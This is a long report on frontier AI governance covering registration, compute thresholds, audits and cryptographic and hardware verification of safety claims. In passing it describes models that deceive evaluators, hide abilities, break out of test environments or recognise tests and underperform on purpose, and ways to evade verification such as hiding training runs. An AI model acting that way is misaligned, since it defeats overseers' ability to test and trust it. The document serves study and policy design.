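The Venice statement makes no exception for open-weight models, and the organisers' summary of the Shanghai dialogue mentions none. The demand for monitoring after release is therefore a heavy burden for developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, which have published the weights of leading models. An authority that accepted a promise of monitoring as part of a safety case would in practice favour companies that keep their weights private, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their most capable models.

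## Registration and independent audits required by states

The Beijing signatories asked each country to "immediately" register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. According to IDAIS, the register should let governments see the most advanced AI within their borders and give them "levers" to stop dangerous models from spreading or running. The Venice signatories also wanted states to require regular testing and independent audits before deployment.

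The European Union and three American states have since passed laws that cover advanced models, and China has had a filing system for generative AI since 2023. These laws give governments much new information, but none of the European or American ones requires a developer to allow an outside audit of a model before release. The assessment in China's system comes before release but mainly concerns the model's output.

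### Notification, registration, licensing and audit

Suppose a company plans to train a model that may be able to attack computer networks. If the law requires *notification*, the company has to tell an authority that the model exists or soon will. Under *registration*, the authority keeps a record, and the company breaks the law if it operates without a current entry. The authority judges the model only under *licensing*, where the company has to wait for permission. A state can require an *audit* alone or combine it with any of these duties.

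The signatories clearly want registration and audits, but their position on licensing is less settled. The "levers" in the Beijing statement imply some power to intervene, because registering a model does not by itself stop anyone from running it. In Venice they suggested that experts approve safety cases, which would be a licence, though only for models above the early-warning thresholds.

The Oxford signatories proposed the broadest registration requirement. IDAIS (2023) recommended registration for the creation, sale or use of models above a capability threshold, "including open-source copies and derivatives". Read literally, this covers a student who downloads an open-weight model above the threshold, and no authority could keep track of everyone who does that. The Oxford signatories also proposed monitoring the large data centres where people train and run such models, which would be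 easier.

### How a compute threshold works

Developers usually estimate the number of operations needed to train a language model as

6 × parameters × training tokens.

The parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. An invented model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore takes

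6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so this model is covered. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶. To reach that with the same number of parameters, the developer would need to train the model on about 83 trillion tokens.

The main advantage of such a threshold is that a developer can apply it before training starts, when there is no model to test. But it measures training compute, and a developer can get a capable model with less of it. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the hypothetical model used 20 billion of its 200 billion parameters, its training would take 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the European threshold.

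Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output, reduces the computing needed even further. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the European threshold, and the model may still gain much of the larger one's skill. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* says the version signed in December 2025 covered distilled models if the computing cost more than $5 million. The final definition uses only the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

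A training threshold also misses what a model gains from more computing power when it runs. As AISI found with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model may solve a harder task without further training once testers lift a limit on tokens. The Beijing signatories wrote "compute *or* capability", which would let an authority add a model to the register after such a result.

### What the laws require before release

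The table gives the position at the end of November 2026.

| Law | Status | Duty before or at release | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, evaluate it and reduce its risks | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a report on the model | The developer, with outsiders if it chooses |
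| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration open | Large developers register the company and publish a report on the model | The developer, with outsiders if it chooses |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to California and New York | Independent auditors, annually from 2028 |
| China's generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | File the service and complete a security assessment before offering it to the public | The internet regulator |

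### The European Union

The AI Act comes closest to the register that the Beijing signatories wanted. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it. Companies reserve computing power long in advance, so they often know before training ends. The Commission keeps a public list of the models with systemic risk. It can also add a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its scientific panel, so the list can include some efficient models that the threshold misses.

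Article 55 requires providers of listed models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. All of this is *required*, so the demand made at Venice for mandatory testing reaches the third grade of uptake in Europe. Article 55 does not require the independent audit proposed at Venice, since providers can do all of the evaluations themselves.

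Whether the accompanying Code of Practice should fill that gap was still "fiercely contested" in March 2025, according to *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), which called for mandatory third-party assessment. The final Code, published that July, partly met this demand. It commits signatories to bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that look for qualified evaluators and cannot find any. The second exception is understandable while there are so few evaluators, but it gives companies little reason to help create more.

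The Code also requires signatories to judge whether the risks are acceptable before continuing with development or deployment, using risk tiers with built-in safety margins, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. If the risks are unacceptable, signatories must take corrective action. This is closer to a red line than anything in the American laws, but the company makes the judgement. The Code is also voluntary, and a provider that doesn't sign can show in another way that it complies with the Act.

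At least one developer, OpenAI, has organised its framework to match the Code. Its Frontier Governance Framework has risk tiers for the four systemic risks that the Code names: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also has sections on reporting about models and on advice from outside experts.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

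These are real means of enforcement in the sense of the Beijing statement, but they mostly work after a model has reached the market. A provider that has notified the Commission can release its model without waiting for an answer, and recalling an open-weight model later would achieve little.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind the law. Legislators may lock in the wrong rules if they act early, but serious harm may occur if they wait. The state therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the means to check it. This is a sensible way to learn, and New York and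 Illinois have taken the same approach. The report favours the law, but its view deserves some caution because one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

"Verify" is the weaker half so far. Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its evaluation system and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Two Californian bills from 2025 dealt with who would do the checking. SB 813 proposed independent organisations that could certify developers, giving those developers some protection against lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state before offering their services. Both count only as *stated* because they are bills.

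New York's law is the only one of these American laws with an explicit register. Under section 1428, in New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The word "develop" covers a company that is still training its model. The state opened its registration portal in November 2026, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

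But the statement describes the company. It must give the developer's names and offices, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact. It doesn't have to identify any model or training run, although the state office in charge may ask for more. New York officials could use the register to find out whom to call in an emergency, but not to learn how many powerful models the company has or where they run. The Beijing signatories had asked for a register of models and training runs to make that information available.

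The penalty for not filing is also small, at $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The law defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue, counting affiliates, so a year of penalties would be at most about 0.07 per cent of a large developer's revenue. A start-up that earns less than $500 million can train a model of any size without registering.

Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from *internal* use, which provide some of the information the register leaves out. Under the current guidance, they should do this every quarter. This may be among the most valuable duties in the law, because models can do harm before release, as they did in July and September 2026.

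Legislators later weakened the testing requirement. The version signed in December 2025 required a developer to test a model before deployment to see whether it created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The final text, in New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), instead requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess such risks. They must also publish summaries of the assessments and their results before or at deployment.

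This makes a company's own promises legally binding. Breaking its framework can cost a large developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, according to Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. The weakness is that a vague framework is harder to enforce. A prosecutor would find it easier to prove that a developer skipped a test it had promised in detail than that it failed to "consider" a danger.

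New York's definition of catastrophic risk sets numerical thresholds for harm, which the Beijing red lines lack. It requires more than fifty people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The causes it names include help with weapons, cyberattacks without human oversight, and a model that evades control. The dollar threshold defines what counts as "serious financial losses", the phrase used in the red lines, though most people would call a loss of $100 million serious.

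On outside evaluation, the New York law mainly requires disclosure. A developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties and report, for each new model, to what extent they were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. The state has founded its own evaluation centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the centre will evaluate advanced systems independently and help officials review the companies' frameworks. The centre could become the kind of auditor the Venice signatories had in mind if it had secure access to unreleased models, but the Act does not require developers to provide that access.

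Illinois's SB 315 contains duties similar to those in the other two laws and also requires annual independent audits of safety compliance starting in 2028. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits.

The Illinois audit still differs in timing from the one in the Venice statement. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about two months apart, and an annual audit could come after both. It would show the public whether the company generally keeps its commitments, including those on security and internal use, which a test of one model would miss, but it would not stop a particular release. The Venice signatories would need both an annual audit of the company and a check on each model above the early-warning thresholds before release.

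### Federal plans

US federal policy moved towards voluntary review in 2026. An executive order of 2 June invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*).

Several leaders of AI companies have asked for more. In July Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the government, modelled on the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Review would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers could deploy a frontier model in the United States only if it passed them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe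 models, like the agency that regulates aviation. Both plans would lead to a form of licensing, and both are only *stated*.

The US government may already have more power than these plans suggest. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5, about a month before Hassabis published, had shown that Washington could switch off a leading model overnight. With a register and published thresholds, companies would at least know in advance which models might be shut down.

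Congress could also weaken what the states have done. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one federal framework, warns that if Congress overrides state laws before building the federal system, there could be a period with neither. The institute adds that loss of control and even cyber capability lack agreed methods of evaluation. The framework leaves CAISI to develop these methods later with the firms it would evaluate.

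### China

China has had a pre-release requirement for longer than any of these jurisdictions. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a service able to influence opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, companies wait for the filing to be accepted before launching, so the system works much like licensing. Formally, this is stricter than anything in the European or American laws.

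The assessment, however, was designed for a different kind of danger. In February 2024 TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, set out the method and listed 31 risks, among them content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, and violations of privacy and commercial rights. The tester draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. Another set contains questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of them.

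TC260 did mention catastrophic risks in that document. It advised companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for people using AI to make malware, biological weapons or chemical weapons. But it required no test for any of these risks, so a model could pass the assessment without anyone checking whether it can, for example, hack into a power company.

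The Interim Measures also apply only to services for the public in China. A company that trains a powerful model and keeps it for research does not have to file, so the filings leave out the training runs that the Beijing signatories wanted governments to see.

The AI Safety Governance Framework covers many more of the dangers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the second edition as a comprehensive account, by China's most influential AI standards body, of how Chinese technical experts understand AI risks. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that gain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities and refuse instructions. It cites reports of models breaking out of test environments and entering real systems. It also says that outsiders can hardly audit the safety mechanisms of closed models, while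 users of open models can remove them.

None of this creates a legal duty. TC260 says the framework is meant to build consensus on how to handle the risks, and PTI reported that China's foreign ministry called its contents recommendations. But according to the Korean news site OhmyNews, the framework feeds into national standards, which feed into rules for each industry, which then shape what companies do. The third edition also contains five grades of risk, which officials could one day use as thresholds.

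Binding rules may come first for AI agents. A May 2026 policy directs developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper agent behaviour. According to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI says would be the world's first.

Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, infer from official signals that China is moving towards a system in which companies could freely release basic open-weight models, frontier capabilities would need a security review and the most sensitive models would stay inside the country. If this became law and the review tested for attacks and weapons, the system would closely resemble the regime the Beijing signatories wanted, with a capability threshold and a check before release.

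### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The companies promised to set up internal controls that monitor what their models can do and how they behave, and to empower a team to run them. An external auditor is to evaluate the controls and the team, and an independent committee of the board is to oversee the team and review the auditor's reports.

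The auditor in this scheme checks whether the controls exist and work. This overlaps with the Venice proposal, since an outsider has to look at how the company makes decisions, but the accord's published commitments do not tie the audit to the release of a model. Each company also picks its own auditor. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts this as a strength because it avoids the delays of having the government license auditors. The drawback is that an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Companies choose their financial auditors too, but public authorities regulate and can punish those auditors, and no comparable supervision exists for AI.

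PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out that the accord carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results. The Cato Institute notes that the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that breaks a public promise, much as it acts against false advertising. But the commission would first have to find out about the breach, which it cannot do from an unpublished audit report. Without published results, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the audits have even begun. For now, this report counts the accord as *promised*.

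### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei also committed Anthropic to let evaluators from outside organisations work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Someone who spends months in a laboratory can read internal records, question the staff and notice a problem while the model is still in training. The Venice signatories wanted auditors to have this access to staff, systems and records, which five days of testing before a launch cannot replace.

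OpenAI has taken the more visible steps since then. Apollo Research plans to place a team at the company, which makes OpenAI's pledge concrete. The pledge will count as *applied* once that team has examined an identifiable model and published its findings. Anthropic's pledge counts as *promised*.

The usual worry about examiners who work inside an organisation is that they come to share its point of view. Bank supervisors have long had this problem, and partly deal with it by rotating examiners between banks. Rotation is harder in AI, where only a few organisations have the skills and some of them depend on the goodwill of a few companies for access.

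China has not proposed anything similar and relies on developers' duties, standards and outside testing. In the United States, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would place independent examiners inside the companies under federal rules, as the government already does with large banks and nuclear plants. Within six months, federal agencies would publish a common scale of hazards with safeguards for each level, and the examiners would check that companies apply those safeguards. Developers could no longer choose their examiners or write the standard the examiners use, both of which the accord and the September pledges allow.

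## Verifying safety claims made by developers and states

An examiner who works inside a company reassures only the people who trust that examiner. American officials working inside OpenAI might satisfy the US government, but the Chinese government would have no reason to believe their reports, and the US government would feel the same about Chinese officials at DeepSeek. The Venice signatories wanted verification for governments that don't trust each other's examiners.

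IDAIS describes two stages of verification. A state would first check a developer's evaluation results and whether the safeguards in the developer's safety case are in place. Later, it might check another state's claims, including what that state declares about its large training runs.

OpenAI claims, for example, that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter protections than the one AISI evaluated. An auditor with access to OpenAI's systems could check this and report its findings. Verification would let a government that trusts neither OpenAI nor the auditor confirm that the model customers use has those protections switched on.

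### Why secrecy matters

The argument for this research is that states keep to limits only if they can check that other states do too, but ordinary inspection would expose secrets that states and companies will not give up. Researchers would therefore have to develop checks that reveal very little before governments could agree on serious limits.

Arms control gives mixed support to the idea that unchecked limits fail, since states will evidently sign a limit they cannot check but may not keep it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) credits new ways of verifying missiles with helping to make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible. But states signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 without any inspection regime, and the Soviet Union then ran a large secret programme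 in breach of it.

Some limits need less checking than others. A government that fears an AI copying itself beyond anyone's control has a reason to prevent this even if its rivals do nothing. Checks matter most where restraint puts the more careful state at a disadvantage. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect limits on advanced AI to create this problem.

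The risk that an inspection exposes secrets depends on what the inspector needs to see. An inspector learns little about AI models by counting the chips they run on, but may learn how to reproduce a model by reading its training code. An open-weight model's weights are already public, though its developer may still want to protect the training data and methods. Testers also have secrets to protect, because a developer that sees an institute's questions about biological weapons can train its model to pass the test, and may learn something about biological weapons.

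*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, argues that greater access can often substitute for missing technology. Low-disclosure checks therefore need not come first, since two governments with enough political will could start with inspectors who count chips.

Dong considers the more likely case, in which governments have little trust in each other, and thinks they should cooperate before trying to rebuild trust. Cold War rivals used seismic monitoring, satellites and on-site inspections so that neither had to rely on the other's good intentions. Dong wants similar verification methods for AI.

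### People, records and chips

The Venice statement names three routes to verification: independent audits, software such as audit trails, and mechanisms on AI chips.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that, until secure technology exists, foreign inspectors could audit a developer by sitting beside its staff while they run the tests. This needs no new equipment, but inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they see is the code the chips are running.

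Governments could also interview staff and protect whistleblowers. If a secret training run needs 50 people, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. With 10 people, it is about 18 per cent. As AI systems become more dangerous and take over more of the research, a violation may need fewer people, which would make whistleblowers less useful.

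An audit trail is a log that nobody can secretly rewrite. It relies on a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing a single weight in a model changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows how to construct a different file with the same fingerprint. Each entry in the log contains the fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering an old entry changes every later fingerprint. An outsider who holds the latest fingerprint can detect the change without reading the log.

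Dong wants such records to show which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Scher and Thiergart say an audit trail could also show how much a developer changed a model between outside testing and release. But a developer can still enter false information, so someone has to check the records against what the machines did.

Mechanisms on chips are meant to verify safety claims. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, can already run a program in an *enclave*, a protected area that the machine's owner cannot look into. The chip can then sign a statement about which program ran, using a secret key that never leaves the chip. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues that all parties can inspect code "down to the byte", but can't inspect a human inspector that way.

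More ambitious designs would count a chip's calculations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares three:

- Thousands of tiny security blocks spread across the chip each hold a usage allowance that falls with every authorised calculation. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, they would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors.
- A separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. It is easier to protect physically, but everything depends on one component, and nobody has published what it would cost in speed.
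- The performance counters already on the chip report its activity. This is the cheapest design and the weakest, because engineers built the counters for debugging and the owner can reach them through the firmware.

Scher and Thiergart also describe a cruder mechanism that needs no access to code. Engineers would connect a group of, say, 128 chips to each other with fast links and to the outside with a very slow one. The group could run a model that answers text questions, but could not efficiently be combined with other groups to train a large model.

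Hardware controls also carry risks. A chip that counts calculations would need few changes to become one that a foreign government could switch off. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of a mechanism that can also enforce rules.

### Confirming a score without seeing the model

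Suppose a developer reports that its model gave dangerous answers to 3 out of 1,000 test questions, and a foreign institute wants to confirm the score. The procedure below simplifies the one in *Attestable Audits* (2025) and uses invented figures.

1. **Commit.** The developer calculates *C* = H(*W*, *r*), where H is the hash function, *W* is the model's weights and *r* is a secret random number. It does the same for the test and publishes both fingerprints with the score. Nobody can work out the weights from *C*, and the developer can no longer substitute another model without changing it. The random number matters most for the test, because an outsider could otherwise guess the questions and see whether the fingerprint matches.
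2. **Agree on the program.** Both sides read the program that will load the model, ask the questions and score the answers. They make sure that it releases only the score, since a program that could print anything else might leak the weights.
3. **Check what is running.** The chip starts the program in an enclave and signs its fingerprint. The institute compares this with the agreed program's fingerprint and checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key.
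4. **Load the secrets.** The developer encrypts the weights and the test so that only the enclave can decrypt them. Inside, the program recalculates both fingerprints and stops if either one differs from the published version.
5. **Run the test.** The program releases a signed statement that links the fingerprints of the model and the test to the score.
6. **Confirm.** The institute checks the signature and sees whether the score is 3 out of 1,000.

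The institute could supply its own encrypted questions in step 4, so the developer would never see them. *Attestable Audits* extends the procedure to customers. The company also serves the model from an enclave, and the customer gets signed evidence linking the model and its audit result to the prompt and the answer. A similar arrangement could settle the dispute over GPT-6.2 Astra if the enclave also ran OpenAI's filters.

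A *zero-knowledge proof* serves the same purpose using mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights and attaches a proof to each answer. The proof shows that weights matching the commitment produce that answer to that question, and reveals nothing else about the weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on a sample of real models. Its test questions were public, however, so the method keeps the weights secret but not the test.

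Such proofs have also been very slow to produce, historically taking many orders of magnitude more computing than the answer itself, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the time from minutes to milliseconds. The developer commits to all the intermediate results of a calculation, then reveals only a few of them for the verifier to check.

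### What a confirmed score leaves open

The institute now knows that the committed weights, run with the agreed program, got 3 out of 1,000 on the committed test. It does not know whether the developer has another model. A developer could submit a harmless model for testing and use a stronger one internally. Signed answers to customers would expose a swap in the public service, but not a model that the developer uses only internally.

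The test may also be useless. A dangerous model will pass with a valid signature if all the questions concern school chemistry, or if it recognises the test and deliberately underperforms. Scher and Thiergart regard secure testing as mostly a set of narrow technical problems, and effective testing as a long scientific project.

Even a valid zero-knowledge proof leaves open what kind of model the committed weights really are, as *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) shows.

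Even a small fix changes a model's fingerprint, so the confirmed score no longer covers the model the developer sells. Requiring a new confirmation is useful when an update makes a model much more capable, as one apparently did with Claude Mythos Preview. But a company that updates its model every week would need a new confirmation every week, or an audit trail showing that the changes were minor.

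The enclave can be trusted only as far as the chip it runs on. Nvidia did not design its protection to withstand advanced physical attacks, and a state that controls the building can take its time attacking the chip. A Chinese institute would also have to trust a signature that depends on an American manufacturer, and an American institute would have the same problem with a Huawei chip. Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trust in the chip, so rivals have good reason to fund faster ones.

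Model size is another obstacle. The weights of the most powerful models can take up several terabytes, and *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that current enclaves are typically impractical for them. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 2-terabyte model would need at least 25 H100s working together under the same protection.

### Checking another state's training runs

A confirmed score concerns one model. Baker and colleagues explain that to check a state's declarations, inspectors have to establish that its declared computing was what the state claims, and that the state did no undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres.

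Much of this research builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). In Shavit's design, the chips' firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory. The developer would keep enough records of each training run to prove to inspectors how it arrived at those weights. A snapshot that no record explains would point to a secret run. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large uncounted stock.

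*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a newer design, in which a device on a data centre's cables fingerprints everything that enters or leaves. The inspecting state receives only the fingerprints. It can later pick any of them and require the operator to send the underlying data to a secure facility, which repeats the calculation without showing the data to the inspectors. Simple optical splitters let the operator see every bit that the inspectors receive, so neither side has to trust a processor that the other built.

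The inspectors can check a random sample of records rather than all of them. If 0.1 per cent of records were false, 3,200 random checks would detect the false reporting about 96 per cent of the time, however much traffic the data centre handles. The arithmetic is the same as for clean test runs. Detecting much rarer cheating would take many more checks.

Repeating a calculation to check it is difficult because chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results. An honest operator might therefore fail an exact comparison. If inspectors allow small differences, a dishonest operator might hide information in them. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions a prototype by Roy Rinberg of Harvard that deals with the first problem.

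Inspectors would then add up the computing they have confirmed. Take an invented data centre with 10,000 chips, which has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a month of 30 days. The inspectors account for 6.9 million, leaving 300,000 unexplained. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the gap is enough for

300,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4.3 × 10²³ operations.

That is about a twenty-third of the European threshold of 10²⁵, so a developer could not hide a run of that size in one month's gap, but could do so if the gap recurred for two years or if 24 such data centres split the work. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to split training with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small sites as well as large ones.

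Operators also have innocent reasons for using more computing than a run seems to need. They often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ operations that took 1.5 × 10²⁵. If an inspector accepted repeated calculations as the explanation without checking, the operator could hide a secret run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

Power meters can provide a second estimate that reveals less. Ansari reports that, in cooperative conditions, classifiers using power consumption, network traffic and other signals identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work.

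None of these methods can find a secret data centre. Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem out and assume someone guards the known site against hidden cables and transmitters. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings, because few companies make advanced chips. States would have to rely on their intelligence agencies to find any sites that chip tracking misses.

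### How ready the methods are

The main studies agree that governments could start soon with people and that reliable technical checks would take years.

| Study | What could start early | What needs more work | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Inspectors who count chips | Proof that a developer trained, tested and released the same model | 1 to 4 years for that proof |
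| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Chip features, network taps and sensors that a determined state can't get round | No overall estimate |
| Harack and colleagues, 2025 | Agreements to pool AI resources | Rules for computing in data centres | Verifiable after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner |
| Ansari, 2026 | Cloud providers' records and rough power monitoring | Meters on chips, proof of training | For meters, 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread |
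| Cankaya and colleagues, 2026 | A demonstration of the cable device | Secure facilities to repeat calculations | A small team for a few months, plus modest parts |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the research community is small. Miles Brundage helped write the RAND and Oxford reports, and Aaron Scher worked on the MIRI and Oxford reports. Isabella Duan of the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, also co-wrote the Oxford report.

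The time estimates also describe different things. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the cost of a demonstration device, which is far from a system that two hostile governments would accept. Ansari, drawing on an earlier study, estimates that meters on chips would take five and a half to eight years to become widespread. If manufacturers had begun in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, that would be between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari warns that by then a few companies may no longer dominate chip production, making it harder for governments to put meters on every chip.

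A treaty may not need tamper-proof hardware. Ansari argues for the standard that nuclear inspectors use, which requires only that tampering leave evidence. A state that breaks a seal reveals that it has something to hide, even if inspectors never find out what.

### The trials so far

Google DeepMind has allowed the clearest test of a commercial model. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outside testers had examined a Gemini model in an enclave that hid the weights from the testers and the questions from Google. The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (2026), identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and the chip as an Nvidia H100.

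Brundage's organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used unpublished questions from the benchmarking group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. Because a state body tested a foreign developer's model without either side revealing its secrets, the method counts as *applied* on this narrow point.

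This was an easier case than the Venice signatories had in mind. The model, which Google calls "frontier class", was a version of Flash Lite, Google's small, cheap line, and was more than a year old. The enclave ran in Google's own cloud, so a suspicious government would still have to trust Google's infrastructure as well as Nvidia's chip. The questions covered harmful content but not cyberattack or self-copying. Google also does not claim in its announcement that the testers could confirm which weights its customers use.

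Still, the pilot was an advance on the previous one, which the non-profit OpenMined ran in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's institute. Both trials used OpenMined's software. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the 2024 trial used GPT-2, an old open model, and public biology questions, so no confidential material would have been exposed if the protection had failed.

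Anthropic has worked on the question that Google's announcement leaves open. In an October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it reports that a prototype running on its production service checks that answers come from a specific set of weights. While building the prototype, Anthropic also began signing all its internal token traffic, and the signatures have already caught one harmless fault. The check protects the company against insiders or intruders who might replace a model. It would count as verification in the Venice sense if a government or another outsider could run it, but Anthropic has not announced such access.

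Engineers are running small-scale tests of verification methods that states could use. Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated calculations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the mechanisms and publishes both its failures and its successes. This makes Lucid's results more useful than a company's own demonstration. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, combines taps, random checks and memory wiping into one system, but the system is only a design.

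No government is publicly known to have used any of these methods to check another government's claims about a frontier model. Ansari finds that in domestic oversight, the European Union, the United States and Britain all rely on the computing figures that developers report, with no independent technical check.

### Who pays for the research

Two years after the Venice dialogue, nobody appears to have created any of the proposed Global AI Safety and Verification Funds. The signatories wanted many governments and philanthropists to contribute so that the research would be independent. Most of the visible money for privacy-preserving tests comes from one American philanthropy, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* lists a two-year grant of $10,943,400 for OpenMined's work with enclaves.

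That is about $5.5 million a year, roughly half of what the American government gives CAISI. It is far below the share of global spending on AI research and development that the signatories hoped for. If that spending were only $100 billion a year, 1 per cent would be $1 billion, more than 180 times the grant's annual value.

The range of donors is also narrow. OpenMined lists Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Meta among its early supporters, so Google helped to fund the organisation whose software later tested its model. The signatories hoped to avoid this kind of dependence, though it doesn't invalidate the pilot, since outsiders can inspect the method. Coefficient Giving also runs an incubator for people who want to found organisations in the field, and the organisers of the May 2026 workshop offered research grants.

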